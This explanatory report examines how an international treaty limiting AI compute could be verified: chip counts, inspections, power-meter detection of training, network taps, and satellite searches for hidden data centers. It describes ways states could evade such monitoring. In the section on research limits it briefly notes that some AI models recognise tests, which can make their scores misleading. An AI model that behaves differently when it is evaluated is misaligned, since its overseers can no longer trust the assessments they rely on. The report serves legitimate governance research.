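In a **directed walkthrough**, an employee carries the camera and the auditor gives instructions. The auditor might ask the employee to turn left, open the third rack and hold up a piece of paper with a code on it. This makes a prerecorded video useless and a synthetic one harder to produce. The walkthrough still doesn't prove where the hall is, because a government could probably falsify the location data.

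In a **random return request**, the verifier picks serial numbers from a register, and the owner has a day or two to send those chips to a nearby office, such as an embassy. The sampling formula works here too. If 1 percent of a country's chips had gone abroad and none could get back in time, 299 requests would have a 95 percent chance of revealing it. At the rate in the supercomputing study, owners of a million chips would replace 4,500 in a year, far more than the 299 requested. BIS could also lend owners replacements.

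Requesting chips for inspection by a deadline would work well against smuggling, because export controls are mainly concerned with which country a chip is in. A treaty verifier also needs to know which building it is in. A state could collect a requested chip from a hidden site in the same country and deliver it on time, so the method's high rating doesn't apply to treaty verification. A much shorter deadline would help, but only for sites close to an inspection office.

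The **signal-delay** check has a similar limit, since it locates a chip too roughly to distinguish two buildings in the same city. Engineers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers that send the signals.

An operator can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but making it look closer is harder because no signal can travel faster than light. Signals in ordinary optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of that speed, so if the verifier assumes an ordinary connection, an operator with an unusually direct one can make a chip seem closer than it is. A cautious verifier calculates the distance at the full speed of light and accepts a larger circle on the map.

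These methods are most useful for deciding where to send people. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a similar order, starting with continuous delay checks, then periodic video, then visits to high-risk sites or wherever something looks wrong.

### Routine, permanent and challenge inspections

Under the New START arms control treaty, each side could make up to 18 routine inspections a year, with up to ten at bases with deployed weapons and up to eight at sites with only nondeployed ones. Inspectors named the site only after arriving in the country, so the host had little time to rearrange anything.

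The quota gave modest odds of detection under the sampling formula. Even if all ten visits to deployed weapons examined a missile, and 10 percent of the missiles carried extra warheads, inspectors had about a 65 percent chance of finding one in a year. If 1 percent did, the chance was about 10 percent. The United States accepted those odds partly because it also had satellites and a continuous flow of data. Data centers may need a larger quota, because in a country with 100 declared sites, 18 random visits a year would reach any given site about once every five and a half years.

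The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 added a permanent presence of inspectors. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Votkinsk factory made a permitted missile that partly resembled a banned one, the SS-20, so the Americans also used an X-ray machine to look at part of the missile inside its canister.

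Gate monitoring is a good model for chip factories and packaging plants, which have few exits and valuable products, but it is harder at a data center. Monitors looking for missiles could ignore most traffic because a missile needs a very large vehicle. An eight-chip server weighs around 130 kilograms and fits in a van, and a single accelerator fits in a backpack, so inspectors would have to search almost every vehicle and perhaps some of the staff. They could reduce the work by having the operator send all computer equipment through one loading bay. Inspectors would then check the racks from time to time to see whether anything had left another way.

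The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a party that suspects another of a violation request a challenge inspection. The inspection can cover any place on the accused party's territory, declared or not, and the accused party can't refuse it. The treaty organization's executive council can block a request it considers abusive, but only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

The timetable may be too slow for chips. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country, then up to 108 hours to let it inside the perimeter, so the host can have five days to remove evidence. A hall with 10,000 H100s contains 1,250 servers, which weigh about 160 tonnes. If 25 pairs of workers each removed two servers an hour, they could clear it in about 25 hours. Chemical weapons often leave traces in pipes and soil, but an empty rack doesn't show which chips it held.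 The remaining cooling plant and power lines would be suspicious, but they wouldn't prove that anyone had broken the limit.

The convention partly addresses this by having the host record vehicles leaving the site, starting 12 hours after the team arrives in the country and continuing until the inspectors can watch the exits themselves. A treaty on AI chips would need to start this recording sooner and let inspectors in within about a day. Satellites could watch the roads in the meantime.

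As far as is publicly known, no party to the convention has requested a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that governments hesitate to accuse a state with a powerful friend. They would let anomalies in computing data trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government had to make the accusation. This would avoid some diplomatic trouble, but every such system produces false alarms. A host might accept one mistaken visit to a military data center and then refuse the next. As a compromise, an anomaly could automatically trigger a question to the host, with an inspection only if the host doesn't answer convincingly within a day or two.

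### Who would inspect, and how many people it would take

Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In two-party treaties, the parties inspected each other in 95 percent of the mechanisms. In treaties with more than two parties, an international institution supplied the inspectors in 47.4 percent of the mechanisms. The researchers conclude that a multilateral AI treaty needs its own inspectorate, because many states can't easily organize visits to one another and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

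The evidence is only suggestive, since several mechanisms often come from the same treaty and an institution carried out the verification in fewer than half of even the multilateral cases. An agreement that began with the United States and China would probably start with each inspecting the other. But many relevant chips and factories are in other countries, whose governments may prefer inspections by an institution to visits from either power. International inspectorates also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states did, which fits the plan to use cameras between visits.

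The IAEA gives a rough basis for estimating staff. By the same authors' count, it carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or roughly 2.3 per facility. Suppose an AI inspectorate covers 500 declared sites. It keeps a permanent presence at the 20 largest and visits the other 480 at the IAEA's rate:

- The 480 sites receive about 1,100 visits a year. If each visit takes four people eight working days, including preparation, travel and the report, that is about 35,000 person-days. At 200 working days a year, it requires around 175 inspectors.
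- A post that someone occupies around the clock needs about 5.5 people to cover shifts and leave. Two such posts at each of the 20 largest sites require 220.

The total is about 400 inspectors, not counting managers, interpreters and analysts. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the chemical treaty, has about 100. If each of the 20 largest sites had thirty resident inspectors, as Votkinsk did, the total would be closer to 800. If a low threshold brought in 10,000 sites and each received the same attention as the 480, routine visits alone would need nearly 3,700 people.

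Andersson Sundén and colleagues worry about pay, because international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. This is a smaller problem for counting chips than they suggest, because a trained data center technician can read serial numbers and run a test program. The inspectorate would need a few highly paid specialists to examine what the chips compute. Even if it paid 400 people $500,000 each, the total would be $200 million a year, less than half of what the Trump administration has requested for BIS in fiscal year 2027.

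### What inspectors learn besides the count

A government may not want inspectors inside its data centers even if it can afford them. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, two political scientists, argue that this reluctance is the main reason arms control is rare. The access that shows a state is complying can also reveal weaknesses that the other side could exploit in a crisis or a war. An agreement is possible only if each state will allow enough access to convince the other that it is complying.

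An article in War on the Rocks gives an example from early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States asked for seven on-site inspections a year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three. Both numbers were political judgments. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests. Better seismology could have lowered the number of inspections the United States needed.

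The same article applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI. A data center is easy to see from outside, like a missile silo, but the same racks can serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the military. That makes it more like a biotechnology plant, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. An inspector who checks chip inventories, network links and utilization may also learn how quickly a country could mobilize its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and which buildings do national security work.

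Better analysis can make this problem worse. A verifier could combine a series of harmless-looking reports with power data, satellite images and job advertisements to work out when a laboratory will finish its next model. The host must also consider what a future AI system might infer from data the verifier stores today. According to the article, improving one part of verification can therefore damage another, because a host that fears better analysis will offer less access, and the remaining doubt gives opponents of the treaty a reason to demand more.

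Managed access is the established way to protect a host's secrets during an inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to a random selection of rooms. If it refuses access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the thing is harmless. Similarly, New START let the host cover warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

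This should work fairly well for a chip count. The inspectors need serial numbers, rack positions and a working test server, but they don't need to see screens, customer names or the model. The operator can wipe a server before the test and keep the inspectors' storage device afterwards, so the inspectors can't leave with any of the operator's data. They learn the number and type of chips, but the parties agreed to disclose those when they accepted the declarations.

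The article in War on the Rocks argues that a verification system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the host check what the inspectors have collected, rather than rely only on a promise that inspectors will ignore what they shouldn't see. A paper form with serial numbers and a yes or no for each test comes close to meeting this standard. The host can read every line before the inspectors take it away.

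Covered equipment is harder to manage in a data center than at a missile base. If an operator may cover a rack because it belongs to a secret customer, it can put undeclared accelerators there. The missile treaties could exempt containers too small to hold a missile, but almost any cabinet can hold a server. Measuring power would partly solve this. A rack of four H100 servers draws around 32 kilowatts under load, while a rack of ordinary storage equipment usually draws far less. Inspectors could put a meter on each covered rack's cable and ask to open the rack only if it drew more than an agreed level. The host could still cheat by switching the chips off during the visit, so the meter would have to stay after the inspectors left.

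In the Super Micro case, the people under inspection allegedly tried to control what the auditors saw, and managed access is also open to this abuse. The host can reasonably decide what to cover, but it shouldn't decide which racks the inspectors check. If it objects to a choice, the inspectors can record the refusal and throw the dice again. An honest operator whose secret racks hold 2 percent of its servers would refuse about six of 299 requests. A much larger number would be grounds for a challenge inspection.

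## Check what the declared chips are used for

The 9,600 H100s in the imaginary data center could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 30 days. Inspectors who counted the chips before and after such a run would find the same serial numbers in the same racks. Training, inference and some scientific computing all consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so the hardware gives few clues about its use.

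A verifier with existing tools can use crude methods that make some kinds of computation impossible, but these also stop legitimate work. Finer methods let that work continue, though they depend more on what the host is willing to show.

| Method | What it shows | What it costs the host | How a host could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off and seal the racks | The chips compute nothing | All use of the chips | A hidden power supply, or dummies in place of the real chips |
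| Remove fast links between racks | No large group of chips can work closely together | The largest models and many simulations | Reconnect the cables, or train in a way that needs less communication |
| Meter the site's power | An upper limit on computation, and perhaps signs of training | Very little | Use an unmetered supply, or smooth the load with batteries |
| Audit logs and job schedules | Whether the operator's account is consistent | Staff time and some secrets | Write false entries from the start |
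| Interview staff | Whether different people give the same account | Some secrets | Coach or threaten the staff |
| Station inspectors inside the developer | The daily work in the places they can enter | Many secrets | Do the forbidden work elsewhere |

### Switch off the chips

Article VII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires continuous on-site verification at every declared cluster, with methods such as cameras, power and network measurements, and reruns of declared work. The treaty's technical body decides whether these methods give enough assurance. Where inspectors can't verify what the chips do, the fallback is to cut their power, which is the surest way to know that they aren't training a model.

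Some sites might have to stay off for years. Scher and colleagues think current technology probably contains security flaws that would let chip owners bypass remote monitoring. They cite an estimate that on-chip controls able to resist a competent state would take two to five years to develop, but they hope engineers could retrofit existing chips in one or two years.

Inspectors can easily check with a power meter that a data center's chips have been shut down. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of how data centers affect power networks, puts their idle power at 20 to 25 percent of full load. A 10-megawatt site would therefore draw at least 2 megawatts with its chips idle, but if they were switched off, it would need little more than the power for its lights and security equipment. But sixteen H100s running in secret would add only 16 kilowatts, which an operator could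 explain as ventilation. Inspectors should therefore unplug the racks, seal the power connectors and point cameras at them as well. The IAEA uses similar equipment, including more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to figures quoted by Scher and colleagues.

### Remove the fast links

Developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips have to combine their results after each step. For a model with 100 billion weights of 2 bytes each, every server has to exchange roughly 200 gigabytes per step. The network links of a modern eight-chip server can carry about 400 gigabytes a second, so the exchange takes half a second. At 25 gigabits per second, the bandwidth in the draft treaty's definition of a cluster, it would take 64 seconds, and the chips would sit idle nearly all the time.

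Answering customers requires much less communication with the outside. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, estimate that a streamed chatbot reply carries about 200 bytes of packaging for each token (a word or part of a word). A server producing 10,000 tokens a second would send only about 2 megabytes of packaging a second. Article VII would therefore let the technical body limit bandwidth between chips so that operators could run finished models but not train large new ones.

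If an operator removed every link between racks, each rack of 32 H100s would have to work alone. At 40 percent utilization, it would need about 25 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, but only 90 days to reach 10²³. Removing the links would prevent large training runs but would not fully enforce the draft treaty's ban on using more than 10²³ FLOP to further train a finished model.

The operator would lose the ability to serve models too large for one rack or run simulations that need many racks. It could reconnect the cables within hours, so inspectors would have to seal the network ports and watch them with cameras. A harder problem is that the chips can exchange results less often. If each step took a second and the chips exchanged results every 500 steps, the 64-second exchange would add only 13 percent to the length of the run, although the model might learn less from each step. The draft treaty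 restricts research into decentralized training methods that would allow development outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues also say that their claim about bandwidth depends on the algorithms of 2025.

### Look for training in the power supply

A verifier can use a site's total energy consumption to estimate an upper limit on its computation. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s uses about 7 gigawatt-hours with 16-bit numbers at 40 percent utilization, or 2.8 with 8-bit numbers at 50 percent. A site that has used only 1 gigawatt-hour since the agreement began can't have completed such a run, even on chips twice as efficient. But a busy 100-megawatt site uses 7 gigawatt-hours in three days, so the energy total rules out very little at large sites.

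Hourly power readings add some evidence about whether chips are being used for training or inference. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* describes training as a steady load near full power for days or months, and inference as a load that varies at random. But an operator could make inference look like training by adding other work in quiet hours, or make training look like inference by pausing it now and then.

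Faster readings are more useful because they can detect a regular pattern in training. Thousands of chips calculate together, then wait while they exchange results, so the AI load falls by about 30 percent and rises again roughly once a second. Customers' requests usually don't produce this pattern.

Researchers have tested three ways to detect training. Rahman and Tajdari (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026) used Nvidia chips' existing counters for quantities such as power, temperature and memory use. Gargiulo and Kulp (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026) simulated a meter on the supply to a whole data center.

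| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings per second | 1 | 10 million | 20 |
| Data | 1,404 runs on nine chip models, with up to eight chips at a time | 1,610 five-second recordings of one chip | Simulated recordings, mostly five minutes long |
| Result without disguise | 98.2 percent of workloads classified correctly | 97 percent classified correctly | At least 96 percent of training detected |
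| Result against the hardest disguise | 43 to 87 percent detected | 48 to 88 percent detected, or at least 98 percent with an extra rule | 27 percent of five-minute recordings detected, and 87 percent of runs within a day |

The facility meter would suit a treaty best, since it could cover a whole building and the verifier would own it, but it is also the least tested of the three. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data center and had to build their own model of how inference uses power. Real training runs speed up and slow down, so their detector divides each recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and looks for a rhythm that changes only slowly from one piece to the next. A simpler test for a fixed rhythm detected 98 percent of simulated runs when the rhythm was steady, but only 23 percent when it drifted moderately.

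In the simulations, the meter had to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second cut detection to about a third. A typical utility meter, which records energy every 15 or 30 minutes, would miss the rhythm, so the verifier would have to install a faster one.

Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways of hiding a training run. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step was effective. It didn't slow the chips down, but it made the model learn less efficiently. In an experiment on a very small model, the version that was hardest to detect needed 93 percent more computation for the same result, which would stretch a 29-day run to 56 days. About one run in eight produced so little evidence that the detection test would probably never have flagged it. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their disguises reduced training speed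 by 28 to 69 percent, which would stretch a 29-day run to between 40 and 94 days.

Kimpson and colleagues conclude that hiding a run is expensive. That would be true for a company in a commercial race, but a government that had already decided to break a treaty might accept a run that took twice as long.

A large battery could hide the rhythm in the chips' power use without slowing training. It would supply power when the chips work and recharge when they wait. Operators may install such equipment anyway to protect the grid. The verifier would then have to put its meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself.

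Honest sites can also look suspicious, because some inference services process requests in regular batches and a chip's power management can produce a slow rhythm. A verifier who ran the one-day test every day at 500 sites, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, would get a false alarm about every two days even if nobody cheated. The test also can't distinguish a forbidden training run from a smaller one that the treaty permits, so it works best at sites where the parties have banned all training.

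The chip counters have a more basic weakness, since a host that controls the machines can send false readings. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their method would need tamper-resistant hardware to work against such a host. With today's chips, it is better suited to a cloud company that wants to know what its customers are doing. The detector also caught as few as 6 percent of cases for some new disguises until Rahman and Tajdari retrained it on similar examples, which a hostile state wouldn't provide.

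### What reinforcement learning changes

All of these tests rely on training and inference being different activities, but reinforcement learning mixes them. A model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the answers, and training then makes the better answers more likely. Attempting the problems is ordinary inference, and it may account for most of the computation.

Rahman and Tajdari note that training on a token takes about three times as much computation as processing it once. Suppose a developer generates ten answers of equal length for every one it trains on. Generating the ten answers takes ten units of computation and training on one takes about three, so generation, or inference, accounts for about 77 percent of the total. If the developer trained on every answer, inference would account for only about 25 percent.

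One data center could generate the answers while another trained on them. A trillion tokens of text take up around 4 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive, so removing fast network links wouldn't stop the transfer. A detector at the first site could correctly classify the work as inference, even though the answers were helping to train a forbidden model. This would violate Aguirre's rule, which counts all computation that affects the finished model, but a power meter couldn't reveal it.

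None of the three studies reports a result for reinforcement learning. The second site might be easier to identify because it does conventional training, but long pauses between updates could weaken the pattern. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts a broader problem. As developers use more computation at inference to make models more capable, the distinction between training and inference may no longer be a reliable basis for regulation. For now, a finding of "inference only" is good evidence against a conventional training run at that site, but much weaker evidence that the site contributes nothing to a new model.

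### Audit the logs and interview the staff

Data centers already log which jobs ran, on which chips and for how long. Inspectors can compare these logs with other records. Suppose the log shows that 2,000 of a site's 10,000 H100s were idle for a week. If idle chips draw 25 percent of full power, the site should have drawn about 8.5 megawatts. If the meter shows 10, the operator has to explain the difference. The volume of data leaving the building should also roughly match the number of answers in the log.

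An operator could still record a training run as a large batch of inference. The recorded hours and power use would be accurate, so to expose the lie, inspectors would need to read the code or find someone who knew about the run.

Inspectors can at least detect whether the operator has rewritten a log. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the hash. The operator could give inspectors a hash of each day's log and keep the log itself. If inspectors asked for one of the logs a year later, they could recalculate its hash and compare it with the one they were given to see whether anyone had edited the file. This uses ordinary software and reveals almost nothing, but it doesn't show that the original log was true.

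Staff may know things that aren't in the records. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview people who work at a site. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes similar interviews with AI researchers and officials, perhaps overseen by the researcher's own government to prevent misconduct. But few employees would accuse their government while one of its officials was listening.

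Confidential reporting is also useful. Scher suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. One credible report could reveal an entire project, but the absence of reports proves little in a country that punishes informants harshly.

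### Station inspectors inside a developer

Inspectors who work at a developer every day can follow its projects and notice when a team disappears or a job runs much longer than planned. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a precedent by keeping full-time inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978 (two per plant, according to Scher and colleagues). Scher proposes that the verification authority station full-time auditors in the organizations most likely to break research limits.

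The developer would have to show outsiders its research plans, and perhaps its code and unreleased models. That is far more than inspectors learn by counting chips, and a rival state would value it highly. The developer could also keep the auditors busy with legitimate work while another team did prohibited work elsewhere. To detect this, auditors would need access to the job schedule and the list of employees, as well as office space on site.

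In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to accepting embedded outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could learn a lot about the two companies and work out what access their job requires.

But a company can give access only to its own offices and systems. Evaluators at Anthropic can't tell China what a classified American laboratory is doing, or tell the United States anything about a laboratory in China. China might also doubt evaluators chosen by an American company. For a treaty, each government would have to give the other's inspectors, or those of a joint body, a right of entry that no company could withdraw. That right would also have to cover government laboratories, since a state that wanted to cheat would probably do so there.

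### Check limits on research

A treaty that limits only computing power leaves developers free to find algorithms that need less of it. The draft treaty therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. Scher lists 28 ways to verify such restrictions. Eight deal with secret projects, twelve with declared organizations, five with declared chips and three with preventing the spread of dangerous models and methods.

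States could start interviews, whistleblower programs and ordinary intelligence work now, without new technology. They could also ask at least five employees from different divisions to regularly sign statements that no forbidden research is under way. Scher considers these statements cheap but ineffective against a highly competent violator.

Other methods need development. Scher ranks automated code review first among the methods for declared organizations, ahead of resident auditors. An AI system would read a developer's code and report only possible violations to human inspectors. It might miss a disguised violation, and inspectors would have to confirm that the chips ran the same code it read. Inspectors could also test new models for unexplained improvements, but some models can recognize tests, so a surprising score would only be a reason to investigate.

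Small experiments are the hardest to find. Scher cites research that found about half the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less than eight H100s' worth of computing capacity to develop. Eight H100s is half the draft treaty's limit for undeclared clusters. But some ideas work only at a large scale, so a secret team might eventually need a cluster that inspectors were watching. Scher therefore wants inspectors to review the code of permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods.

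Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people can do this research, few enough to make interviews practical. Interviews would become less useful if AI systems did most of the research, because a secret project would then need chips and a capable model but few people who might reveal it.

### Network taps and reruns

A verifier could learn much more by rerunning some of the host's work. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a way to do this at existing data centers while protecting the host's secrets:

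1. Devices called taps, fitted to the network cables, record the data that passes through.
2. The taps send a hash of each record to the verifier, while the host keeps the data.
3. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random.
4. The host loads the matching data into an isolated computer cluster, which checks the hashes and reruns the work.
5. The cluster reports only what the parties agreed to disclose, such as whether the work matched the declaration.

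This system could show which model the chips ran and what they did with it, which a power meter can't do. Cankaya says that builders could in principle use off-the-shelf parts. The goal is for the system to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent, and to take weeks or months to deploy. It would also need guards and inspections to prevent tampering. Cankaya describes the design in a working draft and asks security specialists to look for mistakes.

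Cankaya and colleagues have specified one component in more detail, a gateway that hashes all data entering and leaving a data center. They estimate that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. Researchers have tested power sensors on real chips but the facility meter only in simulation, and the gateway is still a specification.

The gateway is meant to stop the operator from secretly sending the results of a hidden training run out through the network. It wouldn't prevent the run itself. A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes, which fits on a thumb-sized drive, so guards would have to search people and equipment at the exits. Cankaya and colleagues suggest more taps inside the data center as an additional defense.

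Rerunning the work is also difficult, and the gateway design doesn't cover how to do it. Chips don't always add numbers in the same order, so rounding errors can make two honest runs of the same program give slightly different results. The verifier therefore has to accept small differences, which a dishonest host could use to hide information. A mismatch could also come from a hardware fault or an error in the checking software. Cankaya wants the parties to measure how often these false alarms happen and agree in advance on how to investigate them. A cooperative data center would be a good place to start measuring, because neither government could interpret a mismatch without knowing how often honest work fails the check.

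## Search for undeclared data centers with satellites and electricity records

Meters, logs and network taps work only at sites the verifier already knows about. To find a site that a party hasn't declared, the verifier has to search the rest of the country for a building that looks or behaves like a data center.

### What shows from above

A data center that draws 10 megawatts has to get rid of about 10 megawatts of heat, day and night. At most large sites, the cooling equipment is outside or on the roof. Epoch AI's *Methodology* names three features that together distinguish AI data centers from warehouses and factories: cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, by a trained imagery analyst, describes how to recognize them.

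| Feature | How it looks from above | What can mislead an analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Data hall | A very large building with a flat, pale roof | Warehouses look similar, but have trucks and loading areas around the edges |
| Cooling towers | Blocks in rows or clusters, with a few large round fans on top | Some data centers don't need them |
| Air-cooled chillers | Long boxes with many small fans | The fans show only in very sharp images |
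| Backup generators | Thin rectangles in neat rows beside the hall, without fans | They can look like storage containers |
| Gas turbines | Larger units with round exhaust stacks | The power plant may be somewhere else |
| Substation | A gray lot with transformers and steel frames | In China and the Gulf it may be inside a building, and it may serve the neighbors |

How much detail an analyst can see depends on how much ground each pixel covers. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with 10-meter pixels, which show cleared land and new roofs. Recognizing generators and substations takes pixels of about 50 centimeters, and counting the fans on a chiller takes 30 centimeters or less. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Imaging a country of a million square kilometers once would therefore cost at least $15 million, and probably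 much more if the images had to be sharp enough to count fans. A verifier would use the free images to decide where to buy better ones.

An analyst has already found a discrepancy between satellite images and a company's account of its construction. Khazna, which is building a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the frames looked nearly complete only in August, though the analyst allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". A verifier could check declared opening dates in the same way, and would have time to do so because most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning.

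Aerial photographs revealed a bigger discrepancy in Memphis, where xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus site but 35 were visible by April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Counting equipment against a treaty limit would work in much the same way.

In both cases, though, the analysts knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists report concludes that ordinary satellite images work well for following construction at a known site but poorly for finding unknown data centers, because the buildings may look too generic. It also calls automated detection "primarily conceptual at present".

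### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI maintains the largest public catalog of AI data centers that relies on satellite images. Its researchers usually get their first lead from a company announcement, a news story, an existing database or a social media post. For example, a news story that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, narrowed their search from the whole country to one county. They then searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land, found some large buildings and matched them to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

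Once the researchers have the building, they buy sharp images and count the cooling units. They also measure the fans. Manufacturers publish specifications for hundreds of cooling products, which show how much heat a unit can remove given its type, its size and its fans. The researchers use these to estimate the capacity of each unit and then calculate:

**IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

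**facility power = IT power × peak PUE**

IT power is the power the computers can draw. The cooling overhead is slightly more than 1 because the cooling plant also removes heat from lights and power supplies. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the whole facility's power capacity divided by the IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others.

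Its worked example is a building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. The image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives about 30 megawatts per tower and 210.5 megawatts in total. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts. If the cooling overhead is 1.1, the computers can draw around 191 megawatts and the whole building can draw around 230 megawatts.

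The last step is to divide the IT power by the power per chip. Epoch AI rarely knows which chips are inside, so it usually infers them from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. For the whole *Google Omaha* site, Epoch AI estimates 237 megawatts of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that ratio, the building with seven towers could run about 160,000 H100-equivalents.

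Estimating computing capacity from power would be much less reliable for a secret site, because the estimate depends on which chips the owner uses, and the owner may be unknown. Epoch AI's *data centers* gives 1,246 megawatts and 1.475 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2 in Memphis, currently the largest site, or 0.84 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents for a site in Inner Mongolia that runs Huawei's less efficient chips, or 2.1 kilowatts each. At those rates, 100 megawatts of IT power could mean either 118,000 or 48,000 H100-equivalents.

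### How accurate the estimates are

The cooling model has a large margin of error, even without the added uncertainty about the chips. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, depending on how the operator runs it. In practice, the estimates have been closer. In two cases where Epoch AI learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exactly right. In others, it compared its estimate with a second one, for example one based on the number of chips, and came out between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit the same reference data after larger errors at first, so the model may be less accurate for buildings outside that data.

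Overall, Epoch AI expects its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80 percent of the time. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, that range is about 70 to 140. This is accurate enough to notice an undeclared 100-megawatt site, but not to check whether a declared site holds 100,000 chips or 120,000.

Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI once applied its formula for cooling towers to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. Other evidence helps catch such errors. Epoch AI had six sources for the power capacity of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

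Some of the best evidence comes from local permits. American operators need an air quality permit for diesel generators, and the application may list every generator, the number of planned buildings and the owner. Generator capacity often matches the site's peak demand, although the largest AI sites increasingly install less. Many governments publish no such records, and a government hiding a data center would not release them.

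Analysts can learn a lot from satellite images even in a less open country. At Horinger, Epoch AI inferred that Huawei's buildings were running, partly from colored streaks over the cooling fans. A satellite records each color at a slightly different moment, so only turning fans leave streaks. Cars outside one building and water vapor above the cooling towers supported the conclusion. Epoch AI also saw that only two of the site's three zones had enough cooling for AI. But Huawei hadn't hidden the site, and the Chinese authorities had held a ceremony when construction began.

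### What share of the world's computing Epoch AI has found

Epoch AI estimates that its catalog covered 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on 6 November 2026, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 78 percent. By late November it listed 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power and 20.4 gigawatts of facility power.

Epoch AI had located only about 15 percent of AI computing power by November 2025, a figure that still circulates. Jacobs, in *A new map reveals the true scale*, mistakenly describes the 15 percent as the part that remained hidden. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* records that coverage had reached 44 percent, across 86 sites, by September 2026. Coverage rose because the researchers examined more sites, which suggests that most of the missing computing power was never secret.

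For the same reason, 45 percent is not the chance of finding a hidden data center. Epoch AI starts with the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, so many ordinary data centers are missing because nobody has looked at them yet. It also acknowledges that the many sites below 100 megawatts may together hold a significant amount of computing power. On the other hand, nearly all the sites in the catalog had owners who announced them, applied for permits or at least didn't mind them being seen. The catalog is most useful to a verifier for ruling out buildings, since analysts don't have to investigate a large hall that matches a declaration.

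### A test of automatic detection

Searching a whole country would require software to screen the images first. The researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier for this in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed the four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts.

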